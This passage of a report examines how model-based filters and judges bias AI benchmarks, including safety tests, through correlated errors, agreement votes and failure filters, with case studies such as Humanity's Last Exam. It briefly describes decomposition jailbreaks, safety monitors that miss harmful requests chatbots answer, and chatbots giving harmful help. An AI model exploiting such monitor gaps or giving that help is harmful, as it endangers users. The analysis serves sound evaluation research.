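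These are exam questions, and models may share misconceptions about chemistry without sharing any about harm. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tests models on a more relevant task, choosing the better of two responses in RewardBench, a general test of judges, and in PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. The table gives the average accuracy of each group of judges and the average correlation between two judges' errors.

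| Judges | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench error correlation | PKU-SafeRLHF accuracy | PKU-SafeRLHF error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 71% | 0.60 |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 65% | 0.32 |
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 65% | 0.29 |

The three leading models made the most similar errors, even though they come from three different companies. On the safety data, they lost most of their advantage in accuracy, but their errors stayed just as similar. The effective number of judges is n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation), so three judges with a correlation of 0.60 provide about as much information as 1.4 independent ones.

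This weakens the case for choosing a filter from a different company as a safeguard, though the choice may still help somewhat. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product labels, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Hossain and colleagues found a much lower correlation, 0.07, between the errors of a leading model and a small open one on RewardBench. A builder could use a weak model as a second filter to catch some of what a strong one misses, although it would also let in many items that don't belong.

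Specialised safety judges overlap as well. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one judge was right 54% of the time overall but only 17% of the time on responses that the other three had all mislabelled. Unanimous agreement among the judges was no guarantee that they were right. (The paper also offers a subset of test items that are easier to judge.)

### When people disagree about harm

All these error rates treat a human label as correct, and people often disagree about harm. For the *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected ratings from 104 reliable raters on each of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. A safety expert also labelled each conversation, and five other experts checked the label. The expert label differed from the raters' majority on 34% of the conversations, with 30% unsafe only according to the expert and 4% only according to the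 majority.

A filter that agrees perfectly with the majority of ordinary raters has 100% recall by their standard but misses about 105 of the 350 conversations by the expert's standard.

Some of this disagreement is error. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reanalysed the DICES ratings and found that some raters had judged the whole conversation when the task was to judge only the chatbot's last response. It also found that demographic groups had different priorities, which better instructions wouldn't change. Benchmarks contain doubtful labels too. *GLiGuard* cites prompts marked as harmful that ask how to "wipe out the competition" or request personal data about Frodo Baggins.

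Models can be more consistent than people. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), three people and three leading models applied the same detailed definitions. On non-violent crime, the people disagreed among themselves on 301 of every 1,000 conversations, and the models on 84. The paper examined 91 cases where the majority of people disagreed with the majority of models, and traced some of them to systematic mistakes by the people. An older comparison, cited in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026), found that GPT-4's safety ratings correlated with reference labels at 0.59 and the median human annotator's at 0.51. But agreement among models is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement among independent people would be, because models that share a mistake will also agree.

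Disputed labels can also make models' errors look more alike than they are. Suppose 50 of 1,000 reference labels are wrong and two models both give the better answer on all 50. Each model also makes 30 real mistakes, unrelated to the other's. Both score 92%, and they appear to share about 51 errors, when about 6 would be expected by chance. The measured correlation between their errors is 0.6, although they have almost no real mistakes in common. Hossain and colleagues found a similar correlation for the leading models on RewardBench. They tested the effect of bad labels by flipping up to 10% of all labels at random, which barely changed the correlation. But they used small open models, whose many real mistakes would hide the effect.

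Bad human labels are unlikely to explain all of the shared errors, though. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each with 100 human labels. All nine models contradicted the human majority on 51 questions, when unrelated errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The models' majority vote was also 22 points less accurate than that of nine independent judges would have been. Differences in how much the questions divide people accounted for at most about a third of such shortfalls across Kohli's datasets. The task doesn't involve judging harm, where people may disagree more, but the results show that models still share errors when the human labels are unusually good.

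The main consequence of disagreement among people is that test builders need to state whose definition of harm they use. Filter recall has no fixed value until that definition is settled. After that, a missed case biases the score in the same way as before, even if other people would have excluded it. Some cases aren't disputed, such as a threat that any native speaker would recognise, written in a language the filter handles poorly.

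### From grading responses to selecting prompts

The studies by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, Beyer and colleagues, and Hossain and colleagues, and *A Coin Flip for Safety*, all measure errors in grading responses, whereas a filter usually selects prompts. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), seven open models produced 41,944 responses, and at least 93% of the responses to malicious prompts were safe. Existing classifiers had been trained on prompts or with other definitions of harm, and at best half of the responses they flagged were harmful.

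The cues also differ. Prompts don't normally open with a chatbot's apology, so the strongest bias that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found has no obvious counterpart in prompt selection. Harmful cases are also much rarer in a typical candidate pool than in the balanced datasets researchers use to test judges. A filter that searches a million chats may need a strict threshold to limit false alarms, and that lowers recall.

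Some evidence suggests that the findings carry over. Alloula and colleagues worked mainly with prompts but also tested responses, and report consistent results for both. The misses in *GLiGuard* are prompts, and Sabadin and colleagues tested individual messages. It therefore seems reasonable to use research on judges to predict which kinds of prompt will be difficult for a filter to label, but a judge's 70% agreement with people is not a reasonable estimate of a filter's recall.

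A correlation between two models' labels also does not determine the size of the bias, because a chatbot can recognise a request as harmful and still answer it. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, compared the labels of classifiers that screen prompts with a chatbot's responses, and found that the classifiers catch a larger share of the harmful requests the chatbot refuses than of those it answers. If dataset filters also miss more of the requests the chatbot answers, they make it look safer than it is.

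The earlier example of a chatbot with a measured failure rate of 5% and a true rate of 12% assumed this kind of overlap. In that example, 80 of the chatbot's 120 failures were among the 200 missed prompts, compared with the 24 expected by chance. That is a correlation of 0.43 between the chatbot's failures and the filter's misses. Correlations between leading judges on safety data are higher, so the example isn't extreme, although the two figures measure different things. None of these studies ran a target model on the prompts that a benchmark's own filter had rejected, which would measure the overlap directly.

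## Filters that keep only items on which models agree

Any single model mislabels some cases, so test builders often have several models label each candidate item, for example as harmful or harmless. They then apply an agreement filter, which keeps only the items whose votes meet a threshold, usually a majority or unanimity.

A related rule keeps a problem only if a strong model can solve it, meaning that the model's answer agrees with the reference answer.

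Both rules are meant to produce clean labels. If five models call a message a threat, it probably is one, and if a strong model independently reaches the reference answer, that answer is probably right. But models can also disagree about a message because it is ambiguous, contains unfamiliar slang or has a well-disguised purpose. The vote count doesn't show why they disagreed, so the filter removes ambiguous, unusual and hard items along with the faulty ones.

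### The arithmetic of a vote

The company in the earlier example has 1,000 harmful prompts in a pool of 10,000. Suppose 800 of the harmful prompts are ordinary and 200 are hard, like the husband's question about location sharing. The company runs three models on the pool, and each misses 10% of the ordinary harmful prompts and 50% of the hard ones. For now, we assume that the models' errors are independent.

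All three models recognise an ordinary harmful prompt 0.9³ = 72.9% of the time, and exactly two do so 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 24.3% of the time. A majority vote therefore keeps 97.2% of ordinary prompts, and a unanimous vote keeps 72.9%. For hard prompts, a majority vote keeps 50% and a unanimous vote keeps 12.5%.

As before, the chatbot fails on 5% of the ordinary prompts and 40% of the hard ones, so its true failure rate is 12%.

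| Filter | Ordinary prompts kept | Hard prompts kept | Recall | Measured failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 720 | 100 | 82% | 9.3% |
| Majority of three | 778 | 100 | 88% | 9.0% |
| All three | 583 | 25 | 61% | 6.4% |

The majority vote has better recall than a single model but gives a slightly less accurate failure rate, because all the extra prompts it keeps are ordinary. Adding more models wouldn't keep more of the hard prompts. If each model misses exactly half of them, so does a majority of any odd number of models, and if each missed 60%, a majority of three would miss 65%.

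Voting improves precision. Suppose each model also mistakes 5% of the 9,000 benign prompts for harmful ones. A single model would let in 450 of them, a majority vote about 65, and a unanimous vote about one.

These results change if the models share errors. Suppose the three models give identical verdicts on a random 60% of prompts and err independently on the rest. Their errors would then have a correlation of 0.6, about what Hossain and colleagues found for leading judges on safety data. The majority vote would let in about 300 benign prompts instead of 65, and would keep 93% of the ordinary harmful prompts instead of 97%. The hard prompts would divide as follows.

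| Models' errors | All three recognise the hard prompt | Split vote | All three miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 12.5% | 75% | 12.5% |
| Correlation of 0.6 | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| Identical | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The unanimous rule keeps more hard prompts when the models' errors overlap. But the models also miss more of them unanimously, and then no disagreement reveals the mistake.

Requiring unanimity can discard most of the questions and still leave wrong labels. In Kohli's test, all nine models were right on only 290 of the 1,000 questions, and all nine were wrong on 51. A unanimous rule would have kept at most 341 questions, up to 15% of them with the wrong label.

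### The malicious-code prompt bank

*A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* reduced 17,175 prompts from four public datasets to 1,942. It separates requests for working malicious software from requests for harmful information, because a chatbot may refuse one kind and answer the other. Five models from five companies voted on each prompt that reached them, and a label needed three votes.

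| Stage | Prompts left | What the stage dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Source datasets | 17,175 | – |
| Choice of subset and keyword rule | 3,133 | 3,200 prompts from MalwareBench, mainly disguised rewordings, and 10,842 from CySecBench, mainly for lacking a command such as "write" or "create a script" |
| Five-model vote | 3,133 | None, according to the paper |
| Length and metadata check | 3,067 | 66 prompts |
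| Choice of scope | 1,942 | 1,125 requests for information from CySecBench |

The vote sorted prompts into two groups, while simpler rules removed nearly all the prompts that were dropped. The project used no human annotators, and the paper reports no check of the 14,042 prompts dropped before the vote. The keyword rule was meant to remove only prompts that nobody could read as a request for code. But "I need something that records whatever my wife types" is a request for spyware that contains none of the listed verbs.

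The paper left out the reworded prompts to keep the effect of disguise separate from the type of request. This is reasonable for its purpose, but it also removes harder cases. The paper reports that MalwareBench's rewordings had lowered models' refusal rate from about 61% to 40%.

The paper also dropped the categories "mixed" and "unclear", partly because the models agreed less often in a pilot that included them.

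The same researchers later expanded the bank and relabelled the original prompts with a new panel. *Code as a Weapon* (Young and Moody, 2026) counts 98 of the original 3,133 prompts as ambiguous in the first release, although the first paper reports none. The first paper also lists 98 prompts on which two of the five models returned no usable label, so missing votes probably explain the discrepancy. The new panel labelled all 98.

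A stricter rule would lose more prompts to missing votes. In the expanded bank, the service hosting one of the models refused to process 123 of the 6,675 prompts on content-policy grounds. Of these, 115 came from a single set of openly harmful requests, 22% of that set. The majority rule still worked because the other four models voted, but a rule requiring all five votes would have dropped all 123 prompts.

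Young and Moody publish the vote on each prompt so that users can apply a stricter threshold. On RedCode, a set of 160 prompts for agents that run code, one model disagreed with the majority on 60. Requiring a unanimous vote would remove 38% of RedCode but only about 3% of the MalwareBench prompts, and the resulting test would be less informative about agents.

### Uneven losses

In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) applied a strict agreement rule to 563,216 chatbot responses to get clean labels for training a small safety classifier. Seven judges labelled each response, and the researchers kept only those that either no judge or at least five judges called harmful. This removed 45% of the data and raised agreement from 0.23 to 0.81, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

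Agreement was lowest, at about 0.10, for attacks that break a harmful request into innocent-looking questions and then ask the chatbot to combine its answers. The rule presumably removed many of these attacks, although they are the kind a safety classifier most needs to learn.

The classifier's F1 score rose from 0.55 to 0.80 when the test data was restricted to cases of strong agreement. Jeon and colleagues take this as a sign that noisy labels had lowered its earlier score, but the restricted set may simply be easier. One of the seven judges, a Claude model, improved from 0.32 to 0.999, partly because the way the researchers built the restricted set made false alarms by the judges impossible.

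A filter can also remove much more of one subject than another. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tests whether a model's stated reasoning determines its answer by inserting flawed arguments and observing the model's response. GPT-5 checked 8,499 of these arguments and rejected 1,313, including 36% of those about code but only 8% of those about logic. This cut code's share of the test from 16% to 12%. Models' reasoning was especially unreliable on code, so reducing its share tends to lower the overall failure rate, even if every rejection was correct. *RFEval* also reports results for each subject separately, which avoids this problem.

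Even an accurate filter can be biased against unclear cases. *ReGround* (Basch, Qu and Gurevych, 2026) used a model to help build a dataset that links peer reviewers' comments to the relevant parts of scientific papers. The model removed links to material missing from the submitted paper. On 300 human-labelled examples, it achieved 97% precision and 93% recall, "with a small bias toward removing ambiguous cases".

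Basch and colleagues also examined 200 comments that their whole procedure had left out. As a dataset builder would want, administrative or vague remarks were more common among these than among the included comments (18% compared with 2.5%). But so were comments on a paper's ideas and novelty (16.5% compared with 11.1%). Such comments often concern a paper's place in its field, so they are harder to link to a particular passage.

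### Keeping only problems that a model can solve

In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026) used models to write physics problems, then had GPT-5 try the 3,699 that passed a quality check. They kept an easy or medium problem if GPT-5 solved it in one attempt, and a hard problem if GPT-5 solved it at least once in three attempts. This removed 18% of the easy problems, 24% of the medium ones and 31% of the hard ones.

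They built the datasets mainly to train small models, and they argue that a problem GPT-5 can't solve would be too hard for those models. The rule also removes problems with faulty reference answers, but it probably removes many sound problems too. Earlier checks by models and people had found ambiguities or errors in fewer than 5% of the problems written by the model that produced the easy and medium sets. Unless those checks missed most of the errors, GPT-5 got most of the removed problems wrong.

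The consequences for a benchmark would be serious. GPT-5 solved 1,092 of the 1,441 medium problems, or 76%, but it would score close to 100% on the ones that remain. A rival that could solve some of the other 349 would get no credit for them. Woodward and colleagues warn that problems written by Gemini or filtered by GPT-5 are likely to favour models from those families. They say this "would affect benchmarking validity" and that they don't intend the datasets for that use. (Some benchmark builders do the opposite and keep only problems that models fail, which creates a different bias.)

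Safety tests can use a similar rule, with refusal in place of a correct answer. The Japanese medical benchmark described earlier did this. The remaining questions are more likely to be really harmful, but the rule removes questions that nearly all the models answer.

### When a smaller, cleaner test is better

The main defence of agreement filters is that wrong labels also distort scores. Suppose two chatbots respond harmfully to 5% and 10% of prompts, and the judge gets a random 20% of its verdicts wrong. The measured rates are then 23% and 26%, so the gap shrinks from 5 points to 3. With 1,000 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −1 to 7 points, which is too wide to show which chatbot is safer. With only 600 prompts but perfect grading, the expected interval runs from 2 to 8 points, which is enough to show that the first chatbot is safer.

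*A Coin Flip for Safety* applies this reasoning in ReliableBench, a subset of "easy-to-judge" behaviours. The paper started with 100 harmful behaviours, such as producing a particular kind of misinformation. It ranked them by how often four judges matched the human labels and kept the top 41. The judges' average accuracy rose from 57% to 70%, but some of this gain was automatic because the paper used the same labels to choose the behaviours and to measure the improvement.

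Choosing by accuracy is safer than choosing by agreement alone. For several behaviours in the paper, the judges were nearly unanimous but consistently contradicted the human labels. A filter based only on agreement would have kept those behaviours.

ReliableBench no longer tests the other 59 behaviours, and the paper warns that evaluations may favour harms that are easy to judge and overlook subtler or more dangerous ones. The paper also released JudgeStressTest, a set of 971 responses that at most one of the four judges labelled correctly. This set is useful for improving judges, but it consists of finished responses from older models, so it can't show how a new chatbot handles the 59 missing behaviours.

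ReliableBench is a sensible way to compare chatbots on the 41 remaining behaviours, but finding rare failures requires a different kind of test. In the voting example, the unanimous rule keeps about 39 of the chatbot's 120 failures, including only 10 of the 80 failures on hard prompts.

The loss is worse when few prompts can reveal a problem. Suppose only five prompts in the pool would expose a dangerous failure, and all five are hard. If the models' errors are independent, the unanimous rule drops all five 51% of the time (0.875⁵), while a single model or a majority vote drops them all 3% of the time.

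### Sending disagreements to people

Builders can have people settle split votes instead of dropping the items. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), a safety test for models that process sound and images, does this when grading responses. Five models vote, and people review every 3–2 split. On a sample of 500 responses, the models' majority matched the human majority 92.2% of the time. The paper attributed 62% of 39 disagreements about whether a response was harmful to borderline severity, 26% to cultural context and 13% to clear mistakes by the models.

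In the voting example, people would have to read about 1,650 split prompts out of 10,000, most of them benign. At thirty seconds each, this would take about 14 hours. If they made no mistakes, recall would rise from 61% under the unanimous rule alone to 97%.

That result depends on the models making different mistakes. If the models' errors had a correlation of 0.6, the reviewers would have only about 660 prompts to read, but recall would be 88%. If the models made identical errors, the reviewers would have nothing to read and recall would be 82%, the same as for a single model.

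The time needed for human review also grows with the amount of data. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, one small model judged about 2.46 million responses three times, each time with different instructions. The three verdicts agreed on 75% of the responses, and 611,710 others went to adjudication. At thirty seconds each, one person would need about 5,100 hours, or two and a half working years, to read those 611,710 responses.

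An easier option is to keep the disputed items and record the disagreement. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) accepts the majority label when three judges split 2–1, and treats the rate of unanimous votes as a sign of a prompt set's difficulty. The judges were unanimous less often on open-ended safety and cybersecurity prompts than on multiple-choice questions, so requiring unanimity would have removed a larger share of the open-ended prompts.

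*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) goes further and marks disputed items as a separate group. It uses 300 items from one dataset, each with two human labels, one under strict rules and one under lenient rules. It calls the 150 items whose labels differ ambiguous and the other 150 clear. It uses human labels so that the grouping doesn't depend on the models under test. With such groups, a builder can compare chatbots on the clear items and still report how often they fail on the ambiguous ones.

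## Filters that keep only items that models fail

Agreement filters tend to make a test easier, but builders often want harder tests because models keep improving. Once the leading models all score above 90% on a test, the differences between their scores are small and partly noise. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) cite such scores on MMLU, a popular set of exam questions, as the reason for writing a harder exam.

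A failure filter is a quick way to make a hard test. The builder runs one or more current models on a pool of candidate items and keeps only those the models get wrong. Choosing safety-test prompts because earlier models misbehaved on them, as OpenAI's staff did, has much the same effect, since a model fails a safety test by misbehaving.

Keeping only items that models fail produces hard tests, but it is unfair to the models used as filters. It also keeps items with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong.

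### Why filter models score too low

The company in the earlier examples has two chatbots. On its 1,000 harmful prompts, the safer one fails 76 times (7.6%) and the other fails 120 times (12%). Suppose the company wants a harder test and keeps only the 76 prompts on which the safer chatbot failed. The safer chatbot now fails 100% of the time. If the other chatbot shares many of its weaknesses and fails on 50 of the 76, its failure rate is 66%, and it looks much safer than the chatbot that is actually safer. The filter removed the other 70 prompts on which it failed, because the safer chatbot handled them well.

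Chatbots also respond differently from run to run. Suppose the safer chatbot gives harmful help half the time on 40 of the 76 prompts and every time on the other 36. If the company runs the test again, it will see about 56 failures. The failure rate falls from 100% to 74%, although the chatbot hasn't changed. If the company ran the second test on a new version, it could easily mistake this drop for progress.

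Keeping the 50 prompts that both chatbots fail would treat the two equally, but it would give an advantage to a third chatbot that wasn't used as a filter.

### AFLite and its 18 filter models

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this unfairness with 18 language models, all tiny by today's standards. They adapted AFLite, an algorithm that removes easy items from a dataset. Their version works as follows:

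1. Train the filter model on a small part of the dataset's training examples, then use it to convert every training example and test item into a list of numbers.
2. Draw random subsets of the training examples and train a simple classifier on each subset's numbers.
3. Have these classifiers predict the answers to the test items and to the training examples they haven't seen.
4. Remove every test item that a large enough share of the classifiers got right, along with the easiest training examples.
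5. Repeat with what is left until a round removes few training examples.

AFLite removes an item when simple classifiers can predict the answer from the filter model's representation of it. The filter model doesn't answer the items itself. In most cases, the first round removed more than half of the test items.

Phang and colleagues used two datasets that test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and two multiple-choice tests of common sense. They filtered each dataset with each of the 18 models in turn, then scored all 18 on what remained. The copies they scored were trained separately from those used as filters, so any link between the two came from the underlying model.

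The filtered tests were harder. On MNLI, one of the sentence datasets, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for random guessing.

Models did especially badly on items that had been filtered using their own underlying model. Almost all fell several places in the ranking, and none rose. The exceptions were the weakest models, which were already at or near the bottom.

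The choice of filter also changed the ranking of models that had no connection to it. Phang and colleagues suggest that filtered tests may be unreliable for comparing models. They also suggest that the remaining items may be so hard that most models are close to guessing, so a few lucky answers can change the ranking.

Five people had labelled each test item in the two sentence datasets, so Phang and colleagues could also check how much people agreed on the surviving items. People agreed less when the filter model was stronger. They had agreed far more often on the items that AFLite removed in its first round. The researchers couldn't tell whether the surviving items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. They suggest that combining several filter models might make the test fairer, but say this wouldn't fix the low agreement, which occurred with every filter model.

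Tests that people write specifically to fool a model show signs of the same unfairness. In two of the three rounds of the ANLI dataset, the writers targeted a model called RoBERTa-Large. It later scored well below chance on those rounds, while most other models scored at about chance. This evidence is more limited, because only two of the 18 models studied had been targets in the datasets examined.

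### The two halves of TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is an early example of a language benchmark that used a failure filter. It tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The researchers wrote questions, tried them on the largest version of GPT-3, and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 questions for the benchmark without trying them on the model.

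Lin and colleagues report each model's average truth score, from 0 to 1, on all the questions and on the unfiltered ones. The scores on the filtered questions can be worked out by subtraction.

| Model | Filtered questions | Unfiltered questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B (the filter) | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
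| UnifiedQA 2.8B | 0.40 | 0.38 | −0.02 |

The model used for filtering scored half as well on the filtered questions as on the unfiltered ones, while the other models' scores changed much less. The largest GPT-3 was less truthful than the 6.7B version on the full benchmark but slightly more truthful on the unfiltered questions.

The benchmark's best-known result, that larger models tended to be less truthful, doesn't depend on this comparison. On the unfiltered questions, the smallest GPT-3 scored 0.38, well above the largest. In GPT-J's family, which wasn't used for the filtering, scores also fell, from 0.38 for the smallest model to 0.29 for the largest.

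The researchers wrote the unfiltered questions after learning what kinds of question fooled GPT-3, so those questions aren't entirely neutral. The difference of 0.14 may therefore understate the filter's effect on GPT-3's score.

### Three named filter models in APEX-Accounting

Builders still use failure filters, and some now name the models involved. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes a bookkeeping test from the companies Mercor and Ramp. Accountants wrote 599 candidate tasks, each set at one of the test's fictional companies. Leading models did too well on the full pool for it to separate them clearly, so the builders kept only the tasks from the hardest companies.

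Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview served as filters. Each company with at least 16 approved tasks was ranked by the three models' average score on its 16 hardest tasks. Tasks from the 10 lowest-scoring companies became the 160-task benchmark, and tasks from the eleventh became a public practice set.

Benchek and colleagues warn that this may have lowered the scores of the filter models and others from the same families. They don't believe it explains the ranking, because they chose tasks by the average of three models rather than the failures of one, and because the filter models' successors, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, came first and third with 56.4% and 51.5%.

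Those results show that a model can rank highly despite the filter, but not how much the filter lowered its score. Claude Fable 5 might have led by more on an unfiltered test. Muse Spark 1.1 came second with 52.6%, only 1.1 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. Muse Spark's developer, Meta, had no model among the filters, so even a small penalty from the filter could have decided the order of those two.

Scores on the public practice set hint at the size of the effect. Its company was the easiest of the eleven for the filter models. On average, the four tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored about 10 points higher on the practice set than on the main benchmark, while the five models from other developers scored about 3 points higher. An unfair filter would produce this kind of gap. But the practice set has only 10 tasks, all about one law firm, and the pattern has exceptions: Grok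 4.5 gained 10 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained fewer than 5. Running all nine models on the rejected companies would measure the effect much better.

Benchek and colleagues also checked for faulty answers. After filtering, accountants who hadn't seen the tasks solved 20 of them from scratch, and their answers conflicted with the official answer on one. That is reassuring, although one faulty task in 20 is compatible with a true rate from below 1% to about 25%.

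### How wrong labels accumulate

A filter that keeps only items that models fail can't separate hard items from items with wrong answer keys. If a photograph of a wolf is labelled "husky", a model that answers "wolf" is marked wrong, so the filter keeps the photograph. Better models won't necessarily help, because a model that recognises every wolf will be marked wrong on every such photograph.

Guo (2026, *Hard or Mislabeled*) measured how quickly these errors build up in ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. Two separate projects had relabelled its 50,000 validation images by hand, so Guo could apply any failure filter and count the mislabelled images that remained. The study used 103 image classifiers, including 66 trained in the standard way on ImageNet's own labels.

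By the relabelling that Guo mainly relied on, 11.1% of all the original labels were wrong. All 66 standard classifiers failed on 1,892 images, and 61% of those had a wrong label. (By the other relabelling, the share rose from 15.7% to 69%.)

A short formula explains the increase. Let N be the number of items in the pool, and let:

- π be the share of all items with a wrong label
- f be the share of all items that survive the filter
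- c be the share of wrongly labelled items that survive
- θ be the share of survivors with a wrong label

The pool contains πN wrongly labelled items, of which πcN survive. The total number of survivors is fN. Dividing one by the other gives:

θ = πcN / fN = πc / f

The filter therefore raises the share of wrong labels whenever c is larger than f, that is, whenever wrongly labelled items survive more often than items in general.

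For the 66 classifiers, f is 1,892 / 50,000, or 3.8%. Rearranging the formula gives c = θf / π = 61% × 3.8% / 11.1%, so the filter keeps about 21% of the wrongly labelled images. It keeps only (1 − θ)f / (1 − π) = 39% × 3.8% / 88.9%, or about 1.7%, of the correctly labelled ones. A wrongly labelled image is therefore about 12 times as likely to be kept as a correctly labelled one.

The same calculation for a filter with only one classifier, called ResNet-50, shows why stricter filters collect a larger share of errors.

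| Filter | Images that survive | Survivors with a wrong label | Wrongly labelled images that survive | Correctly labelled images that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier fails | about 25% | 28% | about 63% | about 20% |
| All 66 classifiers fail | 3.8% | 61% | about 21% | about 1.7% |

Requiring all 66 classifiers to fail reduces the number of wrongly labelled photographs that survive the filter to a third, and the number of correctly labelled ones to about a twelfth. The correctly labelled ones fall further because, with enough classifiers, at least one will usually recognise even a difficult photograph. On a mislabelled photograph, a classifier counts as correct only if it predicts the same wrong label.

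Only 11% of the surviving images were the hard ones a dataset builder would want. These had a correct label and showed a single object, and every classifier got them wrong. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several objects, so a classifier could name an object that was in the image and still be marked wrong.

Guo also ranked the images by the classifiers' confidence in the official label, a common way to find labelling errors. In an equally large set of the lowest-confidence images, 58% had wrong labels, almost as high a share as among the images that passed the filter. A strict failure filter therefore works much like a tool for finding bad labels, but the builder keeps the items it selects in the dataset.

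### Exceptions, and what happens after correction

ImageNet-A, a well-known set of photographs that ResNet-50 classifiers got wrong, doesn't fit this pattern. Guo had one person label a sample of 200 without seeing any model's answers. Of the 140 images that this person could decide on, 10% had a wrong label, which is no worse than ImageNet as a whole. (The other 60 were unclear, so the rate for the full sample could be anywhere from 7% to 37%.)

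One reason is that ImageNet-A's filter let classifiers choose among only 200 of the 1,000 categories. When Guo applied a version of this rule to ordinary ImageNet images, only 2.3% passed. The other results predict about 60% wrong labels for a filter that strict, but the actual share was 24%. Allowing all 1,000 categories let three times as many images through with a similar share of wrong labels, so the restriction had made the filter stricter without making it favour mislabelled images.

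After filtering, people also picked out clear photographs of single objects for ImageNet-A. A similar check may explain another exception, AdVQA, which contains questions that people wrote about pictures to fool a model. Its builders removed questions that annotators judged invalid. Guo found that 10.5% of its official answers were disputed, compared with 19.2% in an ordinary set of questions about pictures.

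Correcting labels can change scores only slightly, even when many of the labels are wrong. ImageNet-Hard consists of images that one model misclassified in all 324 crops the builders tried. About half of the images come from ImageNet, and of those that Guo could check, 32% had no correct label among the answers the benchmark accepts. Guo rescored the models against the objects that people had found in each image, leaving out images that showed none of the 1,000 categories. The best model's score rose from 64.3% to 65.3%, and models in the top ten moved by at most two places. The best model gained credit on many images where the old label was wrong, but it lost nearly as much on images where its answer had matched a wrong label.

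Removing doubtful images has a larger effect. Guo took the 5,735 ImageNet images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong and tested 36 other models on them. These models scored 22% on the full set and 44% on the 444 images that both relabellings confirmed as showing only the labelled object. Some of that gain must come from leaving out crowded scenes, but a test that looks nearly impossible may be only moderately hard once its labels are reliable.

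All of this evidence comes from vision. The formula applies to any test, but the numbers depend on how many items in the pool have wrong answer keys and how well the models do on the rest. Guo's dataset closest to language contained 50,000 questions about pictures, each answered by ten people. For 19% of all the questions, fewer than half of the people gave the official answer. That share rose to 66% among the questions that six models all failed. Such disagreement doesn't always mean the official answer is wrong, but the increase resembles the fall in human agreement that Phang and colleagues found with text.

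### Humanity's Last Exam

The most prominent language benchmark with a failure filter is *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of 2,500 specialist questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Experts around the world submitted questions with answers, and the system immediately tested each question on several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1. A question with a short written answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, since that might have been a lucky guess. About 70,000 attempts produced 13,000 passing questions, which human experts reviewed to choose the final set.

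The highest of the first published scores was 8% on the full set. That figure exaggerates how far models were from expert knowledge, because the tested models included the ones used to filter the questions. A model not used in the filtering would have had an advantage.

In 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for scientific research, checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It estimated that published research directly contradicted about 29% of the answers, give or take 4 percentage points. FutureHouse blamed the exam's incentives. Contributors had to find questions that models got wrong, while reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to verify the answer fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

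Phan and colleagues replied with their own expert review. They put the rate of disagreement with the official answers at 15.4% for the public questions overall and 18% for a chemistry, biology and health subset like the one FutureHouse had examined. With a method closer to FutureHouse's, the rate for the subset rose to 25%, so much of the dispute seems to be about how to count disagreement among experts. Even 15.4% is high for an exam meant to measure the limits of expert knowledge.

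The formula shows how a fairly careful group of contributors could produce this result. Suppose 2,000 of the 70,000 attempts, or less than 3%, had a wrong answer key, and the models "failed" all of them. Those 2,000 would make up 15% of the 13,000 that passed the filter. In practice, contributors often reworked the same question, and the later review must have removed some errors. Nobody has published the error rate among the questions that the models answered correctly, so how much of the problem the filter caused is unknown.

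Several groups have since tried to improve the exam. FutureHouse released a smaller set of vetted questions, and the exam's makers started HLE-Rolling, a version they update in response to corrections. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), at Alibaba, released HLE-Verified, arguing that faulty items can distort comparisons between models. The makers have also released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, reported in October 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond.

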